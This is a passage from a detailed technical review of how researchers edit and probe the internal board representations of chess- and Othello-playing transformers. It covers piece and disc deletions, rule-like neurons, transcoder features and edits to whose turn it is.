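which gives about 0.56 at the first move, 0.39 at the second and just over 0.30 from the fifth on. With a suitable strength, such as 0.3, the edits succeeded about 92% of the time after the first move. Outside a narrow range they did much worse, and the range narrowed as the game went on. Davis and Sukthankar offer two guesses: each new token adds proportionally less to the residual stream, and the activations later in a game hold finer detail that a strong edit overwrites.

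In one example, the network gave 76.4% of its probability to moving White's pawn on e4. After that pawn was deleted with η = 1, the network gave 39% to moving the pawn on d2 and 30% to moving the knight on g1.

The larger study used 0.5 everywhere, which is stronger than the formula recommends from the second move on. This may partly explain why it reached 0.888 and not 0.92.

In a preprint of the larger study, Davis and colleagues also report the results by layer. Editing the input vectors or the first layer has very little effect. The effect becomes substantial at layer 3 and weakens after layer 7. Probes recover the board most accurately at layers 7 and 8, where editing starts to become less effective. The team explains this much as Li and colleagues did for Othello, and advises editing at the layer where the fact first appears.

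Davis and colleagues compared the network's activations at the end of games that reach the same position by different move orders. At every layer, these activations were more alike than those of unrelated positions. Their average cosine similarity, which is 1 for vectors pointing the same way, exceeded that of random pairs by 0.29 at layer 3 and 0.70 at layer 12. The network therefore represents a position largely independently of the moves that led to it, which is a reason to expect the same edit to work in different games. However, the activations still depend partly on the move order, particularly in the layers where editing works best.

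The second result, from the preprint, is that the direction for each piece is roughly the sum of a direction for its colour and a direction for its type, such as "white" and "knight" for a white knight. Deleting a piece along this combined direction therefore reduces the evidence for both its colour and its type.

### Which pieces Davis and colleagues delete

Davis and colleagues take the square that the network predicts next and delete the piece on it. Each move consists of two tokens, a starting square and a landing square. The deleted piece is the one about to move if the network predicts a starting square, or an opponent's piece about to be captured if it predicts a landing square. They drop cases where the landing square is empty, since there is nothing to delete.

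They make their edits after tokens 5, 10, 15 and so on up to 35. Token 0 is a marker for the start of the game, token 1 is White's first starting square, token 2 its landing square, and tokens 3 and 4 are Black's reply. Counting on in fours gives the following, as long as no pawn has promoted:

| Last token read | Next token | Piece on the predicted square |
|---|---|---|
| 5, 25 | White's landing square | black piece about to be captured |
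| 10, 30 | Black's starting square | black piece about to move |
| 15, 35 | Black's landing square | white piece about to be captured |
| 20 | White's starting square | white piece about to move |

The test therefore includes both kinds of deletion. Shifting the count by one token would change the rows, but the test would still include both kinds, because counting in steps of five alternates between starting and landing squares.

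Pieces about to move probably make up most of the cases, because a starting square always has a piece on it, while most moves in the opening land on empty squares and drop out. The unedited score of 41.0% also supports this. Davis and colleagues report that the network gives its favourite move about 60% on average, so deleting the piece that makes this move would leave about 40%. However, according to an appendix, the edits to black pieces used the probe for Black's starting-square phase, which fits black pieces about to move but not black pieces about to be captured.

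The mixture matters because deleting a piece that is about to be captured often doesn't test whether the network responds to the edit. Suppose White's bishop is about to take a knight on c6. If we delete the knight, the bishop can still move to c6, so a network that ignored the edit would get a perfect score. The deletion makes the move illegal only if the capturing piece is a pawn, because a pawn captures diagonally but cannot move diagonally to an empty square.

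Davis and colleagues, unlike Karvonen, also delete kings. The preprint's breakdown of 286,000 edits to black pieces includes black kings. These must have been about to move, since kings are never captured. Without a king there can be no check, so check no longer restricts the remaining pieces. This makes it easier for the network to choose a legal move on the edited board, though the board is no longer a chess position.

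Results in that breakdown are good for most pieces and squares. They are worst for black queens on White's back rank, especially on a1. The team suspects this is because the network handles pawn promotions poorly, since they are rare in its training data and happen on that rank. But the tests stop at Black's ninth move, and a black queen on a1 that early has usually moved there to capture a rook, so promotions may not be the reason.

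### Could the edit simply suppress one piece's moves?

A network could score high on the edited board even if the edit only made it avoid moves by the deleted piece. It might still treat the square as occupied for every other purpose.

An edit that only suppressed the moves made illegal by the deletion would score about 0.99. In the tests by Davis and colleagues, 0.997 of the unedited probability is on moves that are legal on the real board and 0.410 is on moves that are legal on the edited one, so the deletion makes about 0.587 illegal. Setting that part to zero leaves 0.413, of which 0.410 is legal, and rescaling makes the legal share 0.410 / 0.413. This calculation uses averages, and individual positions would vary. The actual edit scored 0.888, less than pure suppression would, so the score alone isn't evidence that the edit did anything beyond suppression.

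Their notation makes the worry worse because the deleted piece's square is itself a possible output when the network is about to predict a starting square. An edit could succeed just by making the token "e4" less likely, without the network inferring anything from the pawn's absence. Karvonen's network outputs moves such as "Nf3" or "c3" character by character and usually doesn't output the starting square, so there is no single token that an edit could suppress in this way.

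Edits made in late layers fail, as they do in Othello. This is evidence against the simplest version of this idea, in which the subtraction acts directly on the output. The deleted piece's moves disappear only after later layers process the edit. But those layers might remove the moves without updating anything else.

Moves that become legal *because* the piece has gone would settle the matter. When a white piece disappears, another white piece may land on its square or pass through it. Suppression can't produce these moves, since they were illegal before the piece was removed and had almost no probability.

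After an edit deletes a piece from the network's internal board, the network sometimes plays moves that are legal only on the edited board. In Karvonen's tests, the share of moves that were legal on the real board fell from about 99.9% to 85.4% after the edit. If the edit had only suppressed moves, the remaining moves would still have been legal on the real board, and the share would have stayed close to 99.9%. Karvonen attributes the fall to moves into occupied squares, such as a queen moving from d3 to c2 after the edit has deleted the pawn on c2. This move is legal on the edited board but illegal on the real one because the queen's own pawn is still on c2.

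His table also allows an estimate of how common they are. Let a be the share of sampled moves that are legal only on the edited board, and b the share legal only on the real board. Moves that are legal on both boards cancel when we subtract one legality rate from the other:

a − b = 92.0% − 85.4% = 6.6%

Since b can't be negative, at least 6.6% of the moves are legal only on the edited board. At most 14.6% are, because that is the share of moves that are illegal on the real board. For the 8-layer network, the same reasoning gives a range of 8.6% to 18.2%. Without the edit, moves legal only on the edited board make up at most 0.2% of either network's moves.

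The edit makes other pieces less distinct, so it likely does some damage to the network, but random errors are unlikely to explain all of these illegal moves. Of the 14.6% of moves that are illegal on the real board, at least 45% (6.6 percentage points) are legal on the edited one. Deleting one piece opens only a few new moves, and random illegal moves would seldom be among them. Deletion can also make a move legal by changing the notation it requires rather than by vacating a square, which may account for a few cases. If two knights can reach d2, the text must specify which one moves, but a plain "Nd2" becomes acceptable once one of them is deleted.

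So the network treats the square as available to other pieces at least some of the time. The figures don't separate moves that land on the square from moves that pass through it. To land a piece there, the network only has to stop treating the square as occupied. To move the queen from d3 through c2 to b1, it must also extend the queen's line past the missing pawn, which is closer to the kind of update that matters for checks and pins.

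The two-token notation would allow a direct test of this. *Efficient and Interpretable Neural Models for Entity Tracking* (2022) notes that a researcher can add a starting square to the end of a game's text and see where the network would move the piece on that square. Its example is the game "e2e4 e7e5 g1f3 b8c6 d2d4 h7h6" followed by "f1", the square of White's bishop. A prediction of g2 would be an error, because White's own pawn stands there. If we deleted that pawn from the activations, g2 and h3 should both become possible. Probability on g2 would show that the network lets the bishop move to the emptied square, and probability on h3 would show that it also lets the bishop pass through.

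### Swapping two pawns

One example from Davis and colleagues avoids the suppression problem in another way, because the move that disappears belongs to a piece they did not edit. After the moves e2e4 d7d5, White's pawn on e4 can capture the black pawn on d5, and the network gives this 75.8%. The team then rearranges Black's pawns with a single vector:

u = W_d7[p] + W_e5[p] − W_d5[p] − W_e7[p]

Each W_s[p] is the probe's direction for a black pawn on square s. The vector moves the pawn on d5 back to d7 and the pawn on e7 to e5. The edited board is the position after e2e4 e7e5.

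The white pawn on e4 now has no legal moves. It can't capture because d5 and f5 are empty, and it can't advance because a black pawn stands on e5. Both changes are needed, since removing the pawn from d5 alone would let the white pawn advance to e5, and adding a pawn on e5 alone would leave the capture on d5 available.

After the edit, the network assigns a negligible probability to moving the e4 pawn and 76% to moving the d2 pawn. The edit did not change e4 or the white pawn on it. Suppressing the edited squares can't explain the result, because White had no moves from them. The network seems to use the new positions of the black pawns to compute that the e4 pawn can't move.

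The probabilities of the remaining moves are less convincing. In human games, White's most common move after e2e4 e7e5 is the knight from g1 to f3. A network that fully represented the position as this opening should favour that move, but the edited network gives a much higher probability to moving the d2 pawn. Its suggested moves are legal, but their probabilities may still reflect the original position or a side effect of the edit. Running the network on the text "e2e4 e7e5" would give the right probabilities for comparison. This is a single example in a very familiar position, so it shows that such an update is possible but gives little evidence of how often it happens.

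*Verification of the Implicit World Model in a Generative Model* (2026) concludes that the causal link between the board a probe reads from a network and the moves the network predicts is weak. The paper uses adversarial sequences, which are games chosen to make a network predict an illegal move. When an attack succeeded, the probe's board tended to be closer to the true position than the network's prediction was. Training the network jointly with a board probe also barely reduced its errors.

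The contradiction is smaller than it looks, because the probe in those experiments reads the vector at the very end of the computation, from which the network predicts its next token. Karvonen's deletions also fail at that point, although they work in the middle layers. The attacks do show that a network can represent the position correctly and still predict an illegal move, so an edit that corrects the board representation does not guarantee legal moves.

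### Why these tests rarely involve check

Deleting a piece that shields its own king from check would be the most demanding test, but choosing a piece that is about to make a *legal* move excludes most such cases.

To see why, suppose White's piece is about to move from square s to square t, and compare the position after this move with the edited board. In both, s is empty. Because the move is legal, White's king is safe once the piece stands on t. If the king is in check on the edited board, the move must have dealt with that check, by blocking the attacker's line or by capturing the attacker. This leaves two possibilities:

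- The king was already in check, and the piece was about to block the attack or capture the attacker. Deleting the piece leaves the king in the same check as before.
- The piece was pinned and was about to move along the line of the pin, or to capture the pinning piece. Only in this case does the deletion create a new check.

The earlier example, with a white king on e1, a white knight on e4 and a black rook on e8, would therefore almost never appear in these tests. A pinned knight never has a legal move, so a network that almost always plays legally would almost never choose to move it. Pinned pawns, bishops, rooks and queens can sometimes move along the line of the pin. If a white rook stood on e4 instead, for example, it could legally capture on e8, and deleting it would put the king in check.

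New pins are somewhat more common. Suppose Black has a bishop on b4, and White has a knight on c3, a pawn on d2 and the king on e1, all on one diagonal. Neither the knight nor the pawn is pinned, because both stand between the bishop and the king. If the network is about to advance the pawn and we delete that pawn, the knight becomes pinned and all its moves become illegal. A network that failed to account for this would put only the probability it gives to knight moves on illegal moves, which would be too little to notice in an average over thousands of positions.

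Deleting an enemy piece that is about to be captured can end a check or a pin. This usually gives the capturing piece more freedom, so a network that doesn't update the check or pin can still play to the same square. The scores of 92% and 0.888 are therefore compatible with a network that updates checks and pins well, badly or not at all. To find out which, researchers would have to select positions where the deletion changes a check or pin, or read checks and pins from the activations after the edit. Karvonen's code can already label pins and attacked squares for training probes, but the script that deletes pieces records only the probe outputs for the deleted piece type and for empty squares.

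## How an edited disc reaches the predicted move

An edit to a disc changes the residual stream, but the predicted move changes only if later parts of the network respond to the new value. In Othello-GPT, much of that response comes from neurons, the units that make up each layer's MLP. Each layer has 2,048 of them. A neuron takes the residual stream vector x and computes

a = w·x + b
x′ = x + g(a)v

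Here w is the neuron's input weights, b is a constant and v is its output vector. The function g is close to zero when a is negative and close to a when a is large, so the neuron fires only if x points far enough along w. When it fires, it adds a multiple of v to the stream, and this can raise or lower the score of a particular move. (The formulas leave out a rescaling of x before each MLP.)

Suppose an edit adds αd to x, where d is the probe's direction for the new state of a square. The neuron's input a then changes by α(w·d), which can switch the neuron on or off. If w and d are at right angles, this change is zero and the edit has no direct effect on the neuron.

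### One neuron and three squares

Nanda describes a neuron of this kind, number 1393 in layer 5 (the sixth of eight layers, which these studies usually number from 0). Its input weights respond to three neighbouring squares on a diagonal, which he labels C0, D1 and E2. The neuron fires when C0 is empty, D1 holds an opponent's disc and E2 holds a disc belonging to the player to move. This pattern makes C0 a legal move, and the neuron's output raises the score of C0.

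Suppose this diagonal is the only line that makes C0 legal, and an edit turns the disc on D1 into mine. The neuron's input drops, and the neuron stops adding to the score of C0. Every longer line on the same diagonal also needs your disc on D1, so no other neuron for this diagonal should fire, and the network should no longer predict C0.

Changing E2 to yours is a harder case. The neuron switches off again, but if F3, the next square along the line, is mine, C0 is still legal because a move there now encloses two discs. C0's score stays high only if another part of the network detects this longer line. The predicted moves would then be the same as before the edit, but different neurons would produce them.

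An edit must also come early enough. Changing D1 after layer 5 has run does not remove the output the neuron has already written. This would explain why late edits change the probe's reading but not the moves.

Nanda inferred the rule from the neuron's weights and from the positions where it fires most strongly. Nearly all its strong activations occur when the pattern is present, but the neuron sometimes stays off even when the pattern is there. It also slightly raises the score of D1, which is odd because D1 is occupied. He suspects that the rule has another condition he missed.

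*othello gpt 1* (2025), a blog post about a network for a 6×6 board, describes a similar neuron that fires when F2 is empty, F3 holds an opponent's disc and F4 holds the current player's disc. In the latent saliency maps of *Linear Latent World Models in Simple Transformers*, edits that would make an illegal move legal raise its score, and edits that would make a legal move illegal lower it, which are the effects such neurons would produce.

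### Hundreds of local rules

Lin and colleagues (2024) proposed that much of Othello-GPT works through many separate rules that each cover a small part of the board. Singh and colleagues, who extend that work in *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT*, report that Lin's team found neurons in layers 4 to 6 that detect the patterns that make particular moves legal. Causal tests confirmed that these neurons contribute to the predictions.

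Other neurons help work out the board. One in layer 1 marks B4, C4 and D4 as theirs when the latest move was on A4 and both B4 and C4 are occupied. This can be wrong because, if C4 already belonged to the player who moved, flipping stops there and D4 could hold anything. Other parts of the network have to correct such mistakes.

Lin's team also used a technique called the logit lens, which applies the network's final step to vectors from earlier layers to turn them into move scores. According to Cao and colleagues, the resulting scores for legal moves rose gradually from layer to layer.

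Rules for legal moves can be both local and exact, because one flanking line is enough to make a move legal. There are 960 such patterns across all combinations of playable square, direction and number of enclosed discs, and 304 of them enclose a single disc. A network with a correct detector for each pattern would get every legal move right without any neuron covering the whole board. Othello-GPT has more than enough neurons for this, but training may not have produced a detector for every pattern.

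Singh and colleagues measured how many neurons follow such rules. For each neuron, they trained a decision tree to predict its activity from the answers to up to four yes-or-no questions, such as whether D1 is yours. The questions could concern the state of any square, the latest move or the discs it flipped. In layer 5, the trees explained more than 70% of the variation in activity for 913 of the 2,048 neurons, or 45%. Neurons that fit such rules were concentrated in layers 5 and 6. Trees that used the board state decoded by the probes did about as well as trees that used the true board, as one would expect if the neurons respond to the directions that researchers edit.

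Four questions are too few to cover every square in many patterns. A line that encloses three discs involves five squares, and 428 of the 960 patterns are at least that long. Some neurons that the trees describe badly may therefore follow longer rules, although others may not follow any rule.

This account has less support for the neurons that flip discs after a move. Maar (2025), in *Exploring how OthelloGPT computes its world model*, assigned neurons to flipping rules such as "one disc flips, up and to the left, against a disc on C2". He then fixed all other neurons in a layer at their average activity and checked whether the layer still flipped the right discs. The layer did no better than when every neuron was fixed, except in later layers, where he had left many neurons unfixed. Maar calls this mild evidence against the idea that individual neurons carry out readable rules, and adds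 that his code may contain a bug. His result concerns how the network builds the board, whereas a disc edit changes the board afterwards, so the edit's effect depends more on the neurons that detect legal moves.

### Removing the neurons for one pattern

A decision tree can describe a neuron well even if the neuron has no effect on the output. Singh and colleagues therefore replaced the activity of the rule-like neurons with their trees' predictions, and the network still predicted legal moves accurately. When they instead removed these neurons or fixed them at their average activity, accuracy dropped sharply, most of all in layers 5 and 6.

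They also tested individual patterns. For each of the 60 playable squares, they chose two three-square patterns that each make a move there legal, one along a diagonal and one along a row or column. They picked one of the two at random and zeroed the neurons that their trees had matched to it. They did this in positions where only that pattern was present and, as a control, in positions where only the other was present. If the neurons detect that particular pattern, zeroing them should make the network worse at predicting the move in the first set of positions and have little effect in the second.

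| Effect on the move (48 squares outside the central 4×4) | Removed neurons match the pattern | Control pattern |
|---|---|---|
| Average fall in score | 1.85 | 0.68 |
| Average fall in probability | 6.2 points | 3.1 points |
| Probability falls below 10% of its original value | 34.4% of cases | 7.9% |
| Probability falls below 1% of its original value | 7.7% of cases | 0.8% |

A fall of 1.85 in score makes a move about a sixth as probable relative to moves whose scores don't change, while a fall of 0.68 makes it about half as probable. The neurons are therefore somewhat specific to their pattern. Singh and colleagues summarize the difference as roughly five- to tenfold, but this holds only for the strictest measures and outside the centre of the board. Over all 60 squares, the move's probability falls below 1% of its original value in 5.8% of cases, compared with 1.5% for the control. The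 squares next to the four central ones seem to share more of their neurons.

In about two-thirds of cases, the move keeps more than a tenth of its probability after the neurons that supposedly detect its pattern are removed. Singh and colleagues conclude that other mechanisms also predict these moves. The trees may also have missed some relevant neurons.

The usual count of wrong moves doesn't take probabilities into account, so it reflects little of the damage. Outside the centre, accuracy falls by only 0.16 percentage points. In one example, a legal move's score fell from 8.6 to 4.0, making the move about ninety times less probable relative to moves whose scores stayed the same. It still counted as correct because illegal moves scored lower, at about 2.2.

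### Finer edits in a 6×6 network

A single neuron often responds to several unrelated patterns, so it is hard to state the neuron's rule or interpret the effect of removing it. Zhang (2026), in *Interpreting Othello-Playing Transformers via Sparse Dictionary Learning*, tried to separate these patterns in a six-layer network for 6×6 Othello by training sparse autoencoders on the residual stream and a transcoder for each layer. A transcoder replaces a layer's MLP and does the same job using a large dictionary of features, only a few of which are active at once. Each transcoder had 8,192 features. On average, 10 to 30 were active in most layers and 228 in the last. Replacing an MLP with its transcoder hardly changed the network's accuracy in any layer.

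Decision trees matched 58.1% of the transcoder features in the first layer almost perfectly (an F1 score above 0.99), but only 1.8% in the last layer. Singh found the later layers the most rule-like, but by a different standard, so the two results may not conflict. Many early features record a simple fact that one question can settle, such as "nobody has played on square 27". If Zhang's threshold is lowered to 0.90, trees match 71% of the features in the last layer, though mostly with long rules that are hard to understand. Zhang sees the decline across layers as support for describing Othello-GPT as a "bag of heuristics".

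Zhang then ran six causal tests on a single game, one of which resembles the disc edits in the earlier experiments. Eight moves into the game, the opponent had a disc on square 8 (squares are numbered from 0 to 35). Zhang set to zero the nine layer 4 features whose rules concerned this disc, which should make the network represent square 8 as empty or as the current player's own. The predicted probability of a move to square 6, which is legal only on the edited board, rose from 0.02% to 7.37%. Removing an unrelated feature left it at 0.02%.

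The edit added the new move, but it should also have removed moves 2 and 3, which are legal only on the real board. Their combined probability fell only from 25.7% to 21.8%, possibly because deleting "the opponent owns this disc" puts nothing in its place, while an ordinary disc edit pushes the activations towards a definite new state. When Zhang removed only three features, the old moves' combined probability fell further, to 17.5%, so the nine features evidently do not all have the same effect.

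The same edit in layers 2 and 3 had almost no effect. Zhang suggests that later layers recompute the missing fact or that other features also encode it.

A second disc edit, using the sparse autoencoder in layer 4, raised the probability of moves that should be legal only on the edited board from 20.0% to 34.1%. This result is harder to trust because a network that rarely plays illegal moves should not have given these moves 20% before the edit. The same method gave a more convincing result on another square, where it raised the probability of such moves from 1.1% to 21.8%.

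The remaining tests changed other inputs to the rules:

- Zhang swapped two first-layer features so that the latest move registered as square 18 instead of square 32. Moves legal only after 32 fell from 12.7% to 0.2%, and the move legal only after 18 rose from 0.05% to 14.1%.
- Deleting the feature for "nobody has played on square 16" cut the probability of that move by over 90% at all 14 points where it was legal. A similar test on square 19 also made that move much less likely.
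- Deleting a feature with a complicated rule raised the total probability of legal moves from 75.1% to 91.4%, so at that point in the game the feature was contributing to a mistake.

These results all come from features Zhang picked in one game, so they show that such features can drive predictions but not how often they do.

### Moves that appear before the board

If the network first works out the board and then applies its rules, a researcher should be able to read the board from an earlier layer than the legal moves. Nanda and colleagues checked this by finding, for each position, the first layer at which their probe read all 64 squares correctly and the first layer at which the logit lens gave the right set of legal moves. Early in the game, the board usually came first. From about move 30, the legal moves sometimes came first, and this became more common as the game went on.

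Requiring all 64 squares to be correct is strict, since a legal move depends on only a few of them. The team therefore repeated the test, first requiring 90% of the board to be correct, and then only the squares that make each move legal. Late in the game, the moves were still often correct before the squares were.

Nanda's team suggests that a simpler method may be enough late in the game. After the first layer's attention, a probe can already distinguish empty from filled squares with 98.9% accuracy. Late in the game few squares are empty, and each is more likely to be a legal move. A rule such as "this square is empty and my discs surround it" could therefore give a good guess without the full board. The probes also read the board less accurately at this stage. The team could not tell whether the network computes the board less accurately because an easier method is enough, or uses another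 method because it cannot compute the board well.

Disc edits could fail to change the predicted moves if the network has a second route to them. A route that uses the list of past moves, or facts that the edit doesn't change, would keep producing the legal moves of the unedited board. The team tested edits in 1,000 positions after move 30 and found an average error of 0.112, compared with 1.988 without an edit. The edits removed about 94% of the baseline error, compared with 96% for flips in the main test. The board representation therefore still controls the predictions late in the game, even though the right moves for an unedited board may appear before that representation is complete.

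Early layers may make a quick prediction that later layers correct from the board, or the quick method may itself use some of the edited directions. The experiment can't distinguish these possibilities because the edits change many layers and could affect both methods. A better test would edit the board once, just after the legal moves first become readable. If the predictions still changed to match the edited board, later layers must be able to override the early prediction.

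### Several routes from one board

Maar also found a sign of redundancy at the end of the network. He removed everything layers 1 to 6 had written for the latest token, except what the last layer's attention could pass on. The network's first choice was then illegal in 0.061% of cases, compared with 0.007% normally. A neuron in layer 5 can raise a move's score by writing directly to the residual stream, but the last layer can evidently recover most of that information through attention.

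The board appears to have no such backup. Singh and colleagues trained a linear probe on the vectors after layer 5, and it read the board with 99.4% accuracy. They then deleted the probe's directions from the vectors and trained a new probe on what was left. The new probe scored 33%, the same as guessing at random among the three states of a square, so they concluded that the network holds only one linear representation of the board. That score is suspiciously low, since Nanda and colleagues got 61.8% by guessing the most likely state of each square at each turn. Singh's team may have weighted the three states equally, or the second probe may have failed to train properly. The result also doesn't rule out a nonlinear copy.

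If many rules in the network use the same board representation, that would explain why editing a disc works better than removing neurons. Removing the neurons for one pattern leaves intact the other rules that predict the same move, but editing the disc changes the input to every rule that depends on it, so their outputs should all change together.

### Which edits should work and which should fail

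Local rules should work even on boards that could never occur in a game, because the individual lines on such a board can still be ordinary. Li and colleagues' edits to unreachable boards support this.

Changing several discs at once should also work if the resulting lines are familiar. Lee and colleagues' multi-disc edits, which had errors close to zero, support this. In *Exploring the Limits of OthelloGPT's Emergent Representations*, Baldwin (2024) flipped two discs in one position by editing a single layer. The newly illegal moves vanished from the predictions, and the newly legal ones became as probable as the other legal moves. Nanda's untuned two-disc edit had a weaker effect.

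Baldwin also replaced the whole board. He used the probe in reverse to turn a position from one game into a complete activation vector, then wrote it over the vector from another game. In about 28,000 such replacements, the predictions matched the new board best when he made the change after layer 4 or 5, counting from 1. In the example he shows, the predictions separate legal from illegal moves clearly, though not perfectly. Replacements at earlier layers mostly reverted to the real board. Those at later layers erased what the network had already computed about legal moves, which fits the idea that neurons around this depth turn discs into moves.

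When an edit changes a disc the researcher didn't mean to change, the network's predicted moves should still fit the board it now represents. In one of Baldwin's examples, an edit to A1 also flipped B2. The network then gave B4 a low probability, which was wrong for the intended board but right for the one with both discs flipped.

Local rules are most likely to fail on rare patterns. If training produced no detector for a line that encloses six discs, or only an approximate one, an edit that completes such a line should fail to make the network predict the move as legal. Only 36 of the 960 patterns are that long. The error counts from the main disc edits are averaged over many positions, so a failure confined to these lines would barely change them. Comparing the errors from edits that complete or break long lines with those for short lines would test this directly, but the experiments described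 here did not group edits by line length.

Some neurons may also respond to information other than who owns each disc. Singh and colleagues compared the neurons' input weights with probe directions for mine, yours and empty, and for the latest move and the discs it flipped. If a neuron relies on "this disc has just flipped" as a sign of who owns the disc, changing only the ownership direction gives it conflicting inputs. The predicted move may then depend on whether the network's representation of which discs flipped also changes.

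## Whether other internal facts update after an edit

An edit can produce the right moves without changing everything it should inside the network. Checking what else changed requires reading other facts from the activations after the edit, which few experiments do. The clearest examples in Othello are a student's edit of whose turn it is and an edit of which rules apply.

### Editing one fact and reading another

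Suppose a researcher changes one disc from "yours" to "mine" in the network's representation after layer 3 and wants to know whether the network also updates the legality of a nearby square. The researcher should make the edit once and leave the later layers alone. At each later layer, a probe trained separately on unedited games then reads whether the square is legal. If the update is coherent, these readings will match the square's legality on the edited board.

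If the researcher repeats the edit at every layer, each repetition restores the change and hides any reversion. The repeated edits may also change the dependent fact directly, making it look as if the network had computed the update itself.

The probe that supplied the edit's direction can't be used to check the result, because the edit is designed to change that probe's reading. *How Reliable are Causal Probing Interventions?* (Canby, Davies et al., 2024) instead uses "validation probes", which are trained on different data from the probes that make the edits. The paper tests edits that change whether the language model BERT represents the subject of a sentence as singular or plural. Its *completeness* score measures how fully the edited property takes its new value, and *selectivity* measures how little other properties change. Methods that did better on one tended to do worse on the other,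 and none was reliable at every layer. Both scores are measured at the edited layer, so they don't show how the edit affects later layers.

Selectivity needs a different definition for board games. Canby and colleagues count any change in another property as damage, which makes sense for their sentences because the number of one noun doesn't determine the number of another. In Othello, changing one fact means some others have to change too. The researcher must first use the rules to identify which facts should change and which should stay the same, then score the two groups separately.

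Even a separate probe can respond to an edit before the network has computed anything from it. Suppose the edit adds αd to the residual stream, and let Δ be the resulting change in everything that later layers write. A probe with direction w for some other fact then changes its reading by

α(w·d) + w·Δ

The first term is the overlap between the two directions. Only the second term reflects the network's response to the edit. A researcher can calculate the overlap from the probe and the edit, and should subtract it before concluding that the network has updated the other fact.

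*Low-Rank Dynamics-Effective Latent Carriers for Counterfactual Rollout in Learned World Models* (2026) sets a similar standard for networks that simulate an environment step by step. A single edit must change the immediate reading and also start the intended sequence of events. The result must also differ from those of no edit, a random edit and an edit towards the wrong target.

Predicted moves can't replace these readings, because the moves can be right even when some facts kept their old values, and wrong moves don't show where the problem is.

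Most disc edits don't meet this standard. Lee and colleagues made their edits at every layer and evaluated only the moves. *Linear Latent World Models in Simple Transformers* edited one layer at a time but compared only the output scores, averaged over 50 games.

*What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn* attributes the weaker effect of single edits to the unedited vectors for earlier moves. So if legality keeps its old value after a single disc edit, the researcher first has to check that the disc itself hasn't reverted.

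### Changing whose turn it is

Baldwin trained a network with the same design as Othello-GPT on 5 million random games, a quarter as many as the original used. His network made legal moves in 99.8% of positions. He then asked whether it represents whose turn it is. Counting the moves nearly always gives the right player, but it gives the wrong one after a player has had to pass.

A linear probe identified whose turn it was with over 99% accuracy, and its directions for "black to play" and "white to play" were almost exactly opposite. Because passes are uncommon, a probe that only detected whether the number of moves was odd or even might score almost as well, so the edit is more informative than the accuracy alone.

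Many facts depend on whose turn it is. The network labels each disc "mine" or "yours", so if an edit switches the turn, every disc's label should change. After 20 moves, there are 24 discs to relabel. Empty squares should stay empty, and the legal moves should become the other player's.

In his main example, Baldwin adds the "black to play" direction after layer 1, in a position where White is to move. The board probes show no immediate change, but through the middle layers the network rebuilds the board with the owners swapped, apart from some errors. Its predictions are then nearly right for Black, except that two illegal moves are as probable as the legal ones. Baldwin traces these two moves to the errors, so the network's moves still fit the board it now represents.

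This is good evidence that the network computes ownership from the turn. The board probes are separate from the turn probe, and their readings change only in later layers, so overlapping directions can't account for the swap. By contrast, when Baldwin edited an artificial "player type" feature in another network, the board reading changed immediately. The two wrong moves also suggest that the network uses the rebuilt board to choose its moves. If the turn edit affected the moves separately, we would have no reason to expect the mistakes in the moves to match those in the board.

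In a second example, Baldwin edits the turn after layer 3, in a more crowded position, and the network again produces a fairly coherent board. By that layer, the network has already computed much of the original board. *Linear Latent World Models in Simple Transformers* reports that a probe read 97.1% of squares correctly after layer 3 in another network of the same design. Later layers therefore probably had to replace many labels that earlier layers had written, which is harder than filling in missing ones.

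Attention may explain how they do this. Each layer's attention consists of several heads, which draw on other tokens independently. Nanda and colleagues found heads in Othello-GPT that draw only on the current player's moves, or only on the opponent's. In the network from *Linear Latent World Models in Simple Transformers*, almost all heads in layers 3 and 4 are one of these two kinds, but only about a quarter are in the last two layers. If the turn determines whose moves each head draws on, reversing it would make the heads collect the other player's moves. That would explain both the swapped board and the need to edit early. But Baldwin did not examine the heads, and which moves they draw on may depend on each move's place in the sequence instead.

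Baldwin also repeated the turn edit across many games and measured the error in the predicted moves. Without an edit, the error was about 0.7. Edits after layer 1 often failed in the first few moves but worked consistently later. A strength of 2 at layer 1 gave the lowest average error, and later layers needed stronger edits. His explanation is that the edit works by changing how the network computes the board, which becomes harder once the board is largely complete.

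These averages cover only the moves. The evidence that the board itself changes comes from two examples. Baldwin does not report how many discs swap correctly across positions or compare the edit with a random one of the same strength, so the size of the effect is uncertain. He wrote the report as a student research fellow at the University of Chicago and describes many of its findings as observational and in need of better measurements.

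The edit itself may cause some of the errors in the rebuilt board. Baldwin suggests that it disrupts the order of colours that the network normally uses to work out the board. The list of moves still implies that White is to play, so later layers receive conflicting information.

### Undoing a single flip

Nanda and colleagues edited a fact more closely tied to a single disc: whether the latest move flipped it. In each test position, they picked a disc that had just flipped and subtracted the "flipped" direction for its square. If the network uses this fact, it should then predict moves as if the disc had kept its old colour.

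| Edit | Average error after the edit | No edit | Share of error removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subtract "flipped" | 0.486 | 1.686 | 71% |
| Add the new owner directly | 0.10 | 2.723 | 96% |

Editing the flip clearly affects the moves, but less reliably than editing the owner. One likely reason is that a flip is only evidence about who owns a disc. Subtracting it removes one reason to label the disc as yours, but leaves any ownership label the network has already written. The percentages are not strictly comparable, because the two tests use different discs, and discs that have just flipped affect fewer legal moves on average. Even so, the flip edit leaves nearly five times as many errors as the owner edit.

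These scores do not show whether the network's representation of the disc's owner changed. Later layers may have used the missing flip to relabel the disc as "mine", which would be a coherent update. Alternatively, neurons that detect legal moves may read the flip directly, in which case the moves could change while the rest of the network still represented the disc as "yours".

The "flipped" and "yours" directions may also overlap. The opponent made the latest move, so any disc it flipped is now the opponent's, or "yours" (except when a player has to pass). A probe for flips can therefore be more accurate if its direction partly includes "yours". Subtracting that direction would then weaken "yours" immediately, without any computation by the network. Nanda and colleagues describe the experiment as a modified version of their main one, which edits at every layer, so the overlap could weaken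 "yours" repeatedly.

A better test would remove the ownership component from the "flipped" direction, make the edit once in an early or middle layer, and read the disc's owner in a later layer. Cao and colleagues measured how much a real flip changes that reading. They took 1,000 moves that each flip exactly one disc and compared each with another legal move from the same position that leaves that disc alone. Between the two moves, the probe's reading of "mine" against "yours" for the disc differed by about 14 in log-odds, which multiplies the odds by roughly a million. If subtracting the "flipped" direction fully updated the disc's owner, the reading should shift by a similar amount.

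### Reading whether a move is legal

To test whether a disc edit changes how the network represents legality, researchers need a probe for legality. Cao and colleagues trained two such probes using positions from 800 games. They ran the network on each game up to some move, then ran it again with that last move replaced by an illegal one. All earlier moves stayed the same, so any difference in the activations came from the last move.

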